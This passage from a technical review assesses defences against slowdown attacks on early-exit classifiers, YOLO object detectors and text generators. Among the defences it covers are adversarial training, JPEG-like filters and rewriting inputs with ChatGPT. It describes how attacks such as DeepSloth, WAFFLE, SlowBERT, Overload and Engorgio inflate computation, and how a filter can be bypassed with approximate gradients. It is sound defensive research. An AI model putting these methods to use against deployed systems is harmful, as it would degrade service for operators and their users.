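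The measured protection is best treated as an upper estimate. The experiment covers one network, one image collection and one way of setting the thresholds. Hong and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the model, which implies a fresh search against each trained version, but they don't report a longer search or one redesigned to beat the training. They also don't report how the trained models fared against the version of DeepSloth that preserves accuracy, which may work better against a model that already resists errors. DeepSloth pushes the model's output toward a uniform distribution, which is more than an attacker needs, because a confidence just below the threshold also prevents an exit. A search that tried only to get below the threshold might find slow inputs that DeepSloth missed.

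The accuracy figures may also be too high. Xu, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* that testers who attack through a fixed set of exits can overestimate how well a defence protects these models against attacks that cause wrong answers.

Hong and colleagues suggest that defenders may need a defense outside the model, such as flagging users whose images miss the early exits unusually often. Coalson and colleagues also judged adversarial training ineffective for early-exit language classifiers.

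### Filtering images before they reach the model

Some defenders try to clean the image before it reaches the model, leaving the model unchanged. In *DefQ*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed such a filter against DeepSloth. They intended it for a camera system whose owner has bought a finished model and can't retrain it. The model's first few layers run on a small device near the camera, and images that don't exit there go to a remote server.

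The filter works much like JPEG compression. It cuts the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, called frequencies. Then it rounds the strength of each frequency, which erases small differences. A table of 64 numbers sets how coarse the rounding is. To fill in this table, Qiu and colleagues measured how much the DeepSloth attack changed each frequency in clean images. The middle frequencies changed most.

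The filter's results look better than those of adversarial training. On a VGG-16 model with CIFAR-10 images, the filter raised efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.02 to 0.53 and accuracy from 13% to 72%. On clean images it lowered efficacy only from 0.78 to 0.76 and accuracy from 84% to 82%. The attack removed about 30% of the filtered model's savings, compared with 41% for the model trained on DeepSloth images. The recovery was less complete on the camera. About 55% of clean images left through the first three exits, but only 26% of attacked images did after filtering, so many would still have gone to the server.

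However, Qiu and colleagues made their attack images without taking the filter into account. They argue that an attacker who knew about the filter couldn't use gradients, because rounding has none to follow. They mention the known workaround of substituting an approximate gradient for the rounding step, but "believe" that more advanced methods of hiding gradients would defeat it. They didn't test this, and the earlier failures of gradient masking make it doubtful.

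Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on similar filters in *GateDrain*. (Zonghua Gu is also the first author of the survey of latency attacks discussed earlier.) In their system, a small classifier on a cheap device handles easy images and passes the rest to a large classifier in the cloud. The device keeps an image if the gap between its two most probable labels is wide enough. The decision to stop depends on confidence, as in an early-exit model, but the system isn't strictly one because the cloud classifier starts again from the original image. Their attack narrows the gap until it is just below the threshold, then stops.

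Without a filter, the attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. At least 99.9% of attacked images still went to the cloud when the device used its highest probability or entropy to decide when to stop. In a separate test of smaller changes, half a brightness step per pixel was enough for the attack to succeed almost every time.

Gu and colleagues then tested twelve simple filter settings, applied to images before they reached the device: three strengths each of JPEG compression, random noise and reduced colour depth, along with blurring and random resizing. Strong JPEG compression worked best against attack images made without regard to the filter, lowering the share sent to the cloud to 85.6%. They then repeated the search for attack images with the filter included. When calculating the gradient, the search treated JPEG and other steps that have no useful gradient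 as if they left the image unchanged. For random filters, it averaged over eight random draws at each step. With every setting, at least 99.8% of the new attack images were sent to the cloud. On clean images, the strongest filters lowered the device's accuracy by up to 6.1 points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

These results challenge the belief stated in *DefQ*, as Gu and colleagues say, but they don't refute the defence itself, because *DefQ*'s filter wasn't among the twelve. The filter may be stronger than ordinary JPEG compression, since its rounding table is fitted to DeepSloth. But it uses the same block-by-block rounding, so the approximate gradient that defeated JPEG could be tried on it with little change. Its good results should count only as protection against attackers who don't know about the filter. Gu and colleagues didn't test adversarial training,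 so nobody has yet shown how an adversarially trained classifier would behave in their system.

They did measure one weakness that training on altered images can't remove. Of 8,000 unaltered images, 46% went to the cloud because they were difficult for the small classifier, so an attacker who can choose which images to send doesn't need to alter any. An attacker who doesn't know which images are difficult can try eight at random. In simulations, at least one of the eight went to the cloud 99.2% of the time. A developer could train the small classifier to stop sending such images to the cloud, but on its own it was right on 74% of unaltered images, compared with about 90% for the two classifiers together.

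## Language classifiers that can stop early

Published tests of adversarial training on early-exit language models disagree less than they seem to, because in the tests that measured accuracy, every trained model that still stopped early under attack also lost accuracy. Coalson and colleagues trained such models on hostile text in 2023 and concluded that the training was ineffective. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that a different kind of training almost completely cancelled a similar attack. A third test, also from 2023, found a partial benefit.

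All these tests use small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifiers read a sentence or two and choose between two or three labels. They generate no text, so the most an attacker can do is make them run all their layers. The results aren't evidence about today's chat models, whose computation depends mainly on how much text they generate.

### Three stopping rules and one scale

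The standard BERT has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. ALBERT, a variant used in several of the experiments, has about 12 million. The early-exit versions have a classifier after every layer, and researchers train them on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. In RTE, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP is the same task with questions.

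Coalson and colleagues tested three stopping rules. DeeBERT stops when the output of an internal classifier has low enough entropy. PABEE counts how many times in a row a classifier has repeated the previous classifier's label, and stops when the count reaches a set number, called the patience. With a patience of 6, the model can't stop before layer 7. PastFuture combines the predictions made so far with an estimate of what the later classifiers would predict.

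Some researchers report efficacy and others report the average layer at which the model stops. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, give both for the same 12-layer models. Their results for patience-based models closely fit this formula:

$$\text{efficacy} \approx \frac{12.5 - \text{average exit layer}}{12}$$

In these studies, an average exit at layer 8 gives an efficacy of about 0.38. A model that runs all 12 layers on every input saves no computation, but its efficacy is 0.04 rather than 0 because of how researchers calculate the area under the curve.

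### What slows a language classifier

Accuracy attacks are a poor way to slow these models, as they were for image classifiers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, ran five published accuracy attacks on early-exit versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa (BERT trained for longer on more text). The attacks usually removed only part of the computation saved by exiting early, and some models became faster. In the most extreme case, a RoBERTa model used an average of 5.7 layers for clean question pairs and 1.9 for attacked ones. In one exception, TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, raised the average for a patience-based BERT model from 8.9 layers to 10.6, though SAME, the slowdown attack that Chen and colleagues designed, raised it to 11.9.

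They illustrate the difference with a film review that says the film looks bare "but" goes deeper. The accuracy attacks changed "deeper" and left "but" alone. In their view, the model could still detect that the second half of the sentence mattered more, so it quickly reached a confident prediction. SAME misspelled "but", and the model needed more layers to relate the two halves.

WAFFLE, the attack by Coalson and colleagues, has the same goal as DeepSloth but works on text, replacing a few words with similar ones. The next table gives efficacy and accuracy for the three stopping rules, averaged over the four tasks on which Coalson and colleagues tested all three.

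| Stopping rule | Clean | TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 0.35 / 81% | 0.34 / 67% | 0.13 / 61% |
| PABEE | 0.31 / 87% | 0.22 / 34% | 0.10 / 56% |
| PastFuture | 0.51 / 87% | 0.31 / 45% | 0.16 / 54% |

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable, because PastFuture's efficacy fell furthest. But PastFuture also started with the highest efficacy. If an efficacy of 0.04 is counted as zero savings, WAFFLE removed 71% of the savings under DeeBERT, 78% under PABEE and 75% under PastFuture, which are too close to rank the rules by vulnerability. The comparison also mixes two networks, since DeeBERT ran on BERT and the other two on ALBERT.

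The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model. Zhang and colleagues' SlowBERT attack changes words and characters to delay the exit, and it can estimate the exit layer from the response time. With a patience of 5 on film reviews, it raised ALBERT's average exit from layer 6.4 to 10.9 with full access to the model, and to 10.5 with only the answers and their timing. Reusing text made to attack another model is less reliable. Coalson and colleagues found that texts made to slow a BERT model lowered an ALBERT model's efficacy by only 0.01 to 0.02.

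### Training on hostile text

Coalson and colleagues tested adversarial training on patience-based ALBERT models, using RTE and SST-2. They attacked 20% of the examples in each training batch. For one set of models they used A2T, an accuracy attack fast enough to run during training, and for the other they used a version of WAFFLE built on A2T. They then generated new attacks against the finished models with TextFooler and a stronger version of WAFFLE. They first kept the patience at 6, as in their other experiments, and then lowered it to 2 to encourage earlier exits. The entries give efficacy and accuracy, and the rows without adversarial training come from their main experiment.

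| Task | Training text | Patience | Clean | TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary only | 6 | 0.24 / 79% | 0.22 / 34% | 0.09 / 57% |
| RTE | A2T | 6 | 0.04 / 81% | 0.04 / 8% | 0.04 / 60% |
| RTE | A2T | 2 | 0.13 / 72% | 0.13 / 24% | 0.14 / 59% |
| RTE | WAFFLE | 6 | 0.04 / 78% | 0.04 / 7% | 0.04 / 56% |
| RTE | WAFFLE | 2 | 0.65 / 53% | 0.65 / 53% | 0.65 / 53% |
| SST-2 | Ordinary only | 6 | 0.37 / 93% | 0.26 / 22% | 0.08 / 50% |
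| SST-2 | A2T | 6 | 0.04 / 92% | 0.04 / 5% | 0.04 / 59% |
| SST-2 | A2T | 2 | 0.08 / 89% | 0.07 / 10% | 0.07 / 56% |
| SST-2 | WAFFLE | 6 | 0.04 / 92% | 0.04 / 6% | 0.04 / 61% |
| SST-2 | WAFFLE | 2 | 0.05 / 90% | 0.04 / 7% | 0.04 / 57% |

With a patience of 6, every adversarially trained model ran all 12 layers even on clean text. Before that training, the SST-2 model averaged about 8 layers on clean reviews and 11.5 on attacked ones. The defence therefore made clean reviews take more computation than attacked ones had without it. Lowering the patience to 2 substantially reduced computation only in the RTE model trained on WAFFLE text, which, as mentioned earlier, was barely better than guessing. That model's accuracy and efficacy were also identical on clean text and under both attacks, which suggests that its answers hardly depended on the wording.

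The training also failed to protect accuracy, which is what researchers invented it to do. At a patience of 6, TextFooler cut the accuracy of the trained models to between 5% and 8%, compared with 22% and 34% for the models without this training. Chen and colleagues argue that patience-based models resist accuracy attacks because several classifiers must agree. A model that always answers from its last layer loses that protection, which may explain part of the drop.

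The SST-2 results with a patience of 2 are stranger. Such a model stops as soon as three classifiers in a row give the same label. If each classifier chose between the two labels at random, about 86% of reviews would still stop before the last layer, and efficacy would be about 0.5. The trained models scored 0.05 and 0.08 on clean reviews, so their neighbouring classifiers must have disagreed far more often than chance would predict, even though the models got about 90% of these reviews right. It looks as if the internal classifiers had stopped working properly, perhaps with each one stuck on a single label. Training that made a model cautious about odd text wouldn't produce this pattern. Coalson and colleagues don't report the accuracy of each classifier, so this explanation is a guess.

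"Ineffective" fairly describes these models, since no operator would want any of them. But the experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because it covers only two tasks, one stopping rule and one training method. That method also seems to have damaged the part of the model it was meant to protect.

### A test at equal speed

Chen and colleagues avoided one of these problems by adjusting the stopping rule after training. They made one hostile version of every training example with TextFooler, with another accuracy attack called PWWS, or with SAME. They retrained the model on equal numbers of clean and hostile examples, then adjusted its threshold until it was about as fast on clean text as the original. Patience-based models can match the original speed only roughly, because patience is a whole number. They then ran a new SAME attack on the retrained model.

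They report speedup, which is the total number of layers divided by the number the model ran. The results below for TextFooler and SAME are converted from speedup to the average number of layers run, out of 12.

| Model and task | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, trained on TextFooler | Attacked, trained on SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, MRPC | 6.1 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| PABEE, MRPC | 3.5 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
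| DeeBERT, RTE | 7.0 | 11.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| PABEE, RTE | 6.5 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |

Without a defence, the attack removed between 64% and 83% of the savings from stopping early. Training on TextFooler text reduced this to between 20% and 50%, and training on SAME text reduced it to between 3% and 57%. Training on PWWS text helped less consistently and made almost no difference to DeeBERT on RTE, where the attacked model still ran 11 layers.

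Training on text from TextFooler, an accuracy attack, worked slightly better than training on slowdown text for three of the four models. Chen and colleagues conclude that slowdown text helps more, but this depends on the fourth, the patience-based model for MRPC. Hong and colleagues also found only a small difference between the two kinds of training for image classifiers. Text that causes errors and text that causes delay apparently have enough in common for training on either to help, even though the accuracy attacks themselves cause little delay.

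Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate the retrained models were, on clean text or under attack, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost in exchange for the protection. This matters most for their best result, in which the patience-based MRPC model stopped after 3.8 layers under attack, almost as early as on clean text. A model that gave every pair of sentences the same label would also stop that early.

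### Training on randomly changed text

Zhang and colleagues left defences against SlowBERT to future work and named adversarial training as a candidate. In *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models*, Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues (2024) then proposed a defence for early-exit models, which the survey by Gu and colleagues calls "expedited adversarial training". According to the survey, the developer fine-tunes an early-exit BERT model on texts in which about 20% of the words have been randomly swapped or replaced with synonyms. Under SlowBERT, this training lowered the average exit layer from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than the model's normal exit on clean text. It also lowered accuracy on clean text by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

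The method is fast because it leaves out the search for hostile inputs. In the notation used earlier, the developer replaces the worst change with an average over random ones:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim R} \; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here *R* is the random procedure that alters the words. Training on altered copies of ordinary examples is, by the usual definition, data augmentation and not adversarial training, because no attack algorithm looks for the model's weak points before or during training.

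Training on randomly garbled text might still work. Coalson and colleagues suspect that their attack slows models because the altered text is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifiers lose confidence. Training on garbled text would make it familiar. It could also explain the loss of accuracy. A model that has to give the same answer after a fifth of the words have changed learns to pay less attention to exact wording, which sometimes decides the answer. But the most harmful changes are rare, so training on random ones may not prepare a model for an attacker who searches for them.

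The main uncertainty is therefore whether the protection would survive a new search. Gu and colleagues write that none of the defences they reviewed, which would include this one, had faced an adaptive latency attacker. Their summary doesn't make clear whether the SlowBERT texts were made for the adversarially trained model or reused from the original. If they were reused, the result is much weaker evidence.

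An alternative to any defence that lowers accuracy is to leave the model unchanged and loosen its stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't propose this, but their measurements allow the comparison. For ALBERT on film reviews, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 reduced the average exit under SlowBERT from layer 10.2 to 6.2, while clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.4%. Expedited training achieved about the same exit layer under attack, but it requires retraining. Looser thresholds worked less well elsewhere. At 0.85, BERT still ran 8 layers on attacked reviews, and ALBERT ran 9.8 on attacked sentence pairs. Even so, a loss of 8 to 18 points from retraining seems large, pending a comparison of the two approaches on the same model.

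Varma doesn't treat the problem as solved. The summary of a talk by Varma (2025), in *Multi-Exit Design Across the Language Model Lifecycle*, describes slowdown attacks as an emerging threat that "lacks defenses" and presents her own defense as a lightweight way to improve robustness.

### How far the results conflict

The next table gives the main results as the average number of layers used, out of 12. The figures for Coalson and colleagues are converted from efficacy, and those for Chen and colleagues are averaged over their four models.

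| Test | Clean, after training | Attacked, before training | Attacked, after training | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and colleagues, SST-2, patience 6 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | −1 point |
| Coalson and colleagues, RTE, WAFFLE text, patience 2 | 4.7 | 11.4 (patience 6) | 4.7 | −26 points |
| Chen and colleagues, TextFooler or SAME text | About 5.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 to 8.0 | Not reported |
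| Expedited training, as reported by Gu and colleagues | Not reported | 11.5 | 6.1 to 6.4 | −8 to −18 points |

WAFFLE and SlowBERT were about equally strong against undefended models, pushing them to around layer 11.5, so a weak attack doesn't explain the success of expedited training. The main difference is the standard for success. Coalson and colleagues required a trained model to be both fast and accurate, and rejected the one that stopped early because its accuracy was so low. The survey's statement that expedited training removes the slowdown "almost completely" refers only to the exit layer, and the survey lists the loss of accuracy as a drawback. By the standard of Coalson and colleagues, that 18-point loss might have counted as another failure.

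The stopping rule accounts for more of the gap. Training changes how confident the internal classifiers are and how often they agree, so a threshold chosen beforehand may no longer suit the model. Coalson and colleagues tried only two patience settings, and in most cases the model rarely stopped early with either. Chen and colleagues reset the rule for each model and found that both patience-based and entropy-based models improved, so training probably can help patience-based models.

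Coalson and colleagues also trained on text from a search against the model, whereas expedited training uses random changes. Random changes may be less likely to ruin the internal classifiers during training, though they are unlikely to be inherently better, since a search finds harder examples. Nobody has tested this by training the same model on each kind of text.

Current evidence suggests that training can make early-exit language classifiers harder to slow down, but doesn't restore their normal speed under a fresh attack without a risk to accuracy. The test by Chen and colleagues deserves the most weight on speed, because they equalised the clean speeds and attacked the trained models again. They found that a little under half of the savings were typically still lost, which is close to the image result. Only the other two tests measured accuracy, and both found large losses in the models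 that still stopped early under attack.

### Rewriting the text first

Coalson and colleagues had more success with correcting the text before classifying it, without changing the classifier. They had noticed that 84 of 100 particularly effective WAFFLE texts contained a mismatch between subject and verb, and that 31 had a changed name. So they asked ChatGPT to fix 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks, and gave the results to PastFuture models.

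| Task | Average exit layer, attacked | After rewriting | Accuracy, attacked | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 11.5 | 7.5 | 54% | 66% |
| QQP | 9.6 | 7.1 | 56% | 80% |

On clean text, these models stop at about layer 6.5 for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and layer 6.3 for QQP. Rewriting therefore recovered roughly three-quarters or more of the lost savings. It also recovered some of the accuracy, which on clean text was 86% for MNLI and 92% for QQP. The samples are small, and the accuracy gain on MNLI amounts to six texts.

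Correcting the grammar alone didn't help. When Coalson and colleagues accepted only the correctness suggestions from Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, the average exit moved by at most 0.1 layers on either task. (Their text seems to swap the names of the two tasks here, but this doesn't affect the result.) They also found the same grammatical errors in text from ordinary accuracy attacks, which cause little delay. ChatGPT probably helped by finding natural replacements for odd word choices, which a grammar checker leaves in place if the sentence is grammatical.

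The test has two gaps. The attacker didn't know about the rewriting, so nobody searched for text that would still slow the classifier after ChatGPT had edited it. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible. They also didn't rewrite clean text. An operator would have to rewrite every input, because it wouldn't know in advance which ones were hostile, and this could change the meaning of some clean texts and reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

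The larger problem is that the countermeasures need too much computation. Coalson and colleagues found that they took longer to run than the undefended classifier takes on average, and write that this would make them "useless from a pure runtime standpoint". They present the experiment as a way to understand the attack. They suggest a model such as Vicuna-13B as an in-house alternative to ChatGPT, but it has about 13 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as BERT, and the defence can save at most a few layers of computation in the smaller model. The defence would also run a text generator on every request, and an attacker could try to make that generator produce long outputs.

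## Object detectors

The clearest reported success of adversarial training against slowdown attacks is with object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find in an image. Wang and colleagues presented this defence in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and reported that detectors trained this way kept their normal speed under three published attacks. Several features of detection make such training easier, and text generation lacks most of them. Researchers in a separate study also question how much harm these attacks do in practice.

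### How phantom objects slow a detector

Wang and colleagues tested detectors from the YOLO family, which examine thousands of positions in an image at once. The detectors propose candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, a confidence score and a probability for each label. They usually propose several overlapping boxes for a single car, so they need a step called non-maximum suppression. According to *Overload*, this step discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest by score, calculates how much each pair overlaps, and then removes the duplicates. The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

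The comparison of pairs is what makes this step vulnerable. A hundred boxes form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 boxes form about 50 million. Wang and colleagues describe the time for *n* boxes as constant up to some number $N_t$ and quadratic beyond it:

$$T_{\text{nms}} = \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}}, & n \le N_t \\ a\,n^2, & n > N_t \end{cases}$$

The neural network itself does the same work on every image of a given size, so the attacker tries to increase *n*. Small pixel changes make the detector report "phantom" objects on empty road or sky. Daedalus, the earliest of the three attacks, shrinks the phantom boxes so that few overlap enough to be removed. Phantom Sponges applies one fixed change to every image and is designed to preserve the real detections. Overload raises the boxes' confidence and steers the search towards particular parts of the image.

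Faster hardware doesn't remove the problem. On small devices, most of the extra time goes into comparing boxes, while on desktop graphics cards it goes into moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor. Wang and colleagues found that the two strongest attacks, Phantom Sponges and Overload, pushed processing past 33 milliseconds per frame even on an A100, a data-centre chip.

### How the defence works

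The defence uses the objectness loss as a smooth stand-in for the number of boxes. For a candidate with confidence *c*, this loss is −ln *c* if the box contains a real object and −ln(1 − *c*) if it contains only background. A phantom with a confidence of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while a background box with a confidence of 0.05 adds 0.05. The attack used in training alters each image to raise this loss.

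This works because a phantom object is an error that also adds computation, unlike the extra layers an early-exit classifier runs, which add computation but are not errors. Training a detector to avoid errors therefore comes much closer to training it to avoid extra computation.

Wang and colleagues also found that an attacker needs smaller pixel changes to create phantoms on background than on real objects. They therefore mask the labelled objects from the training attack, so that training concentrates on the background. A larger mask preserves more accuracy on clean images but lets more phantoms through. On one image collection, accuracy under attack was highest when the mask was about 0.9 times the object's size.

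As mentioned earlier, the defence limits the number of boxes to what the device can handle in time. If the device compares boxes at speed *S* and transfers data at rate *B*, and each frame has a time limit *T*, the number of boxes has to satisfy

$$\alpha\,\frac{n^2}{S} + \beta\,\frac{n}{B} \;<\; T - T_{\text{network}}$$

where α and β are constants and $T_{\text{network}}$ is the time the neural network takes. Solving for *n* gives

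$$n \;<\; \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2} + \frac{4\alpha}{S}\,(T - T_{\text{network}})} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues print a minus sign under the root and omit the final β/*B*, presumably by mistake, because their version would allow fewer boxes when more time is available. When comparisons take most of the time, doubling the time available for this step allows only about 41% more boxes. The developer retrains from the original model for each mask size and looks for the largest mask that keeps the average number of boxes below the limit during an attack.

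### Speed under attack

In the main result, measured on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the undefended detector processed 13 frames per second under attack and the adversarially trained one processed 43, or about 23 milliseconds per frame. Wang and colleagues also give timings in a supplement for detectors converted to ONNX and TensorRT, two formats for running models efficiently. The table shows milliseconds per image under the Overload attack.

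| Detector, device and format | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Trained, clean | Trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, Orin NX, ONNX | 30.3 | 100.8 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| YOLOv5s, Orin NX, TensorRT | 19.2 | 87.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5s, Xavier NX, TensorRT | 30.8 | 418.5 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| YOLOv8s, Orin NX, ONNX | 30.1 | 33.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| YOLOv8s, Orin NX, TensorRT | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 |

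Adversarial training removed practically all of the slowdown in YOLOv5s without making the model slower on clean images. This is much better than the result for early-exit models, where attacks still removed around 40% of the savings after training. Even without a defence, the attack slowed the newer YOLOv8s only a little, adding at most 3.5 milliseconds to its time across the four devices in the supplement.

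### What the defence costs in accuracy

The next table gives accuracy as mAP50, a score from 0 to 100 that averages precision over all labels and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the real object by at least half. VOC and COCO are general photo collections, and BDD contains driving scenes. The ranges cover results across the three attacks.

| Detector and images | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Trained, clean | Trained, attacked |
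|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 73.3 | 4.5–12.8 | 68.9 | 50.3–61.3 |
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 51.3 | 7.9–15.1 | 43.6 | 33.4–36.9 |
| YOLOv5s, BDD | 50.7 | 4.7–7.6 | 34.6 | 25.1–28.8 |
| YOLOv8s, VOC | 82.5 | 6.8–18.8 | 72.6 | 66.1–69.7 |
| YOLOv8s, COCO | 57.7 | 10.9–20.1 | 45.7 | 42.0–43.6 |
| YOLOv8s, BDD | 53.4 | 2.6–5.7 | 39.3 | 33.2–36.5 |

The trained detectors are far more accurate under attack, so they didn't become fast simply by reporting nothing. But Wang and colleagues emphasise the accuracy loss of 4.4 points on clean VOC images, the smallest in their results. On driving scenes, YOLOv5s lost 16.1 points, almost a third of its accuracy, and YOLOv8s lost 14.1. They present driving as one of the main uses for the defence, and a car that misses more pedestrians on every trip may be less safe than one that is occasionally slow under attack. Their main timing tests also used VOC images,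 where accuracy fell least.

The paper also compares its method with MTD, an older form of adversarial training for detectors that wasn't designed for latency attacks. On driving scenes, YOLOv5s with MTD scored 34.0 on clean images and 24.5 to 28.1 under attack, almost the same as with the new method. The new method had a much clearer advantage on clean VOC images, where MTD lost 15.6 points. This suggests that general adversarial training already makes detectors report fewer phantom objects, although the accuracy scores don't show how fast the MTD detectors ran.

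### Whether the protection would survive a new attack

Wang and colleagues tested published attacks and don't describe redesigning any of them to defeat their training. Like the other defences in the survey by Gu and colleagues, this one therefore hasn't faced an adaptive attack. An obvious adaptive attack would place its phantoms on top of real objects, because the mask leaves those areas out of training. It would need larger pixel changes there, but the attacker would know which areas to target.

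The results also depend on the strength of the attacks, which Wang and colleagues measured by the total size of the pixel changes. Their strongest attacks measured 70. Under Overload, the trained YOLOv5s's accuracy on VOC was 68.4 at a strength of 30, 59.3 at 50 and 53.3 at 70, so it was still falling at the highest setting. They trained with a much smaller change, which they give as 1/255, or one brightness step. On a 640-by-640 colour image, a common input size for these detectors, a strength of 70 corresponds to a typical change of about 16 steps. Models don't usually resist changes so much larger than those in their training, so the published attacks may have been poorly suited to the trained detectors.

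Speed is probably easier to protect than accuracy. A few dozen phantom detections can ruin a detector's accuracy score, but non-maximum suppression slows down only when there are many more. A better attack could therefore make the adversarially trained detector less accurate without slowing it much.

### Why text generators are harder to protect

The attacker in these tests can make only small, continuous changes to a real image, so the developer can use gradients to search those changes during training. Prompts are not limited in this way and are harder to search. Gu and colleagues write that defences built for pixel changes cannot act on attacks that work through a prompt's meaning.

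Detectors also have a direct proxy for cost, since each candidate's confidence largely determines whether it enters non-maximum suppression. A developer can even approximate the number of boxes itself. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, did this for an attack, replacing the yes-or-no test of whether a box's confidence *c* passes a threshold of 0.25 with

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50\,(c - 0.25)}}$$

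A confidence of 0.24 counts as 0.38 of a box and a confidence of 0.26 as 0.62, so the search can detect small improvements. For a text generator, the probability of the end-of-sequence token could serve as a proxy for output length. But this probability depends on everything the model has written so far, so it is much harder to predict how changing the prompt will affect the final length.

Detectors differ from language models most in their training labels, which show how many objects an image contains and therefore roughly how many boxes the detector should keep. Gu and colleagues also point out that a road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, whereas an operator who limits a model's reasoning can't know how hard the next legitimate question will be. Training a detector to report fewer phantom objects makes it both faster and more accurate under attack, but training a language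 model to write less can make its answers worse, as the work on length penalties showed.

### How serious the attacks are

Monteuuis and colleagues dispute that these attacks are a practical threat in *Latency NMS Attacks*, a paper for NeurIPS 2025. They tested Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to the last of these with EVADE, an evaluation framework they built, and couldn't reproduce the claimed increases in latency. They conclude that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

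The tests reported in the survey by Gu and colleagues covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and three image collections. Attack images made for one YOLO version or model size didn't work on another, so the attacker must know exactly which detector the target uses. The fixed changes used by Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on a different image collection, even when both collections contained driving scenes. The attacks still worked after conversion between software formats.

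Monteuuis and colleagues also considered the maximum number of candidates each model can pass to non-maximum suppression, which is 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. They timed this step with artificial sets of boxes and concluded that, on a graphics processor, no attack could exceed time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. YOLOv8's lower maximum may help explain why Wang and colleagues could barely slow it down.

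The two studies disagree partly because they use different deadlines. A slowdown from 30 to 101 milliseconds breaks the 33-millisecond limit that Wang and colleagues set, but barely reaches the lower end of EVADE's range of deadlines. Deadlines don't explain the whole disagreement, since Wang and colleagues measured more than 400 milliseconds for YOLOv5s on the Jetson Xavier NX. Differences in devices or detector settings could account for the rest. EVADE's conclusion about hardware was calculated from separate timings, so it doesn't rule out the Xavier result.

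Monteuuis and colleagues also lowered the software's limit on the number of detections it returns from 300 to 10. Under attack, the software then returned 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300, compared with 5 on clean images. Gu and colleagues explain that the software applies this limit after non-maximum suppression, so lowering it reduces the work for later stages but doesn't speed up suppression itself. A limit of 10 would also discard real objects on a crowded street. Wang and colleagues chose training partly because they considered any fixed limit hard to set. Still, an operator can change the limit without retraining the model, and can change it back if it causes problems.

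Some newer detectors avoid non-maximum suppression by learning to produce one box per object. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues attacked three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin, and the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. But the phantoms slowed the tracker, the program that follows each object from frame to frame. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, the detector and a widely used tracker together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal and missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. With up to 32 steps, the worst combination took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. Training a detector to ignore phantoms might protect the tracker too, but the only defense Gu and colleagues tested was a limit on the number of detections the tracker receives.

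## Language models that write text

No published study appears to have trained a text generator on attacks that lengthen its output and then measured how much it writes under a new attack. The debate about such training therefore rests on arguments about its cost and on experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write more, not less. Those experiments show that very few training examples can change when a model stops writing, but suggest that the change may apply only to requests like those in the examples.

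### How attacks lengthen a reply

The most direct attacks, such as Engorgio (2024), search for a prompt that makes the end-of-sequence token less likely. Others, such as LoopLLM, push the model into repeating itself. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), once a model has repeated some text, it quickly becomes more likely to produce the same text again.

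They also separate long replies that stay on the task from replies that drift away from it, as endless loops do. An endless loop is an error that also adds computation, like the phantom objects that slow a detector. The difference matters for training because a developer can tell that a loop is wrong without knowing how long the reply should have been, whereas a long, relevant reply may be what an honest user wanted.

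The effect of these attacks varies widely between models. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table gives the average output length in tokens. The repetition attack tries to make the model repeat a short phrase. Chatter, the paper's own attack, leads the model to keep doubting its answer.

| Model | No attack | Repetition attack | Engorgio | Chatter |
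|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | 424 | 1,159 | 569 | 13,346 |
| QwQ-32b | 991 | 829 | 1,450 | 3,298 |
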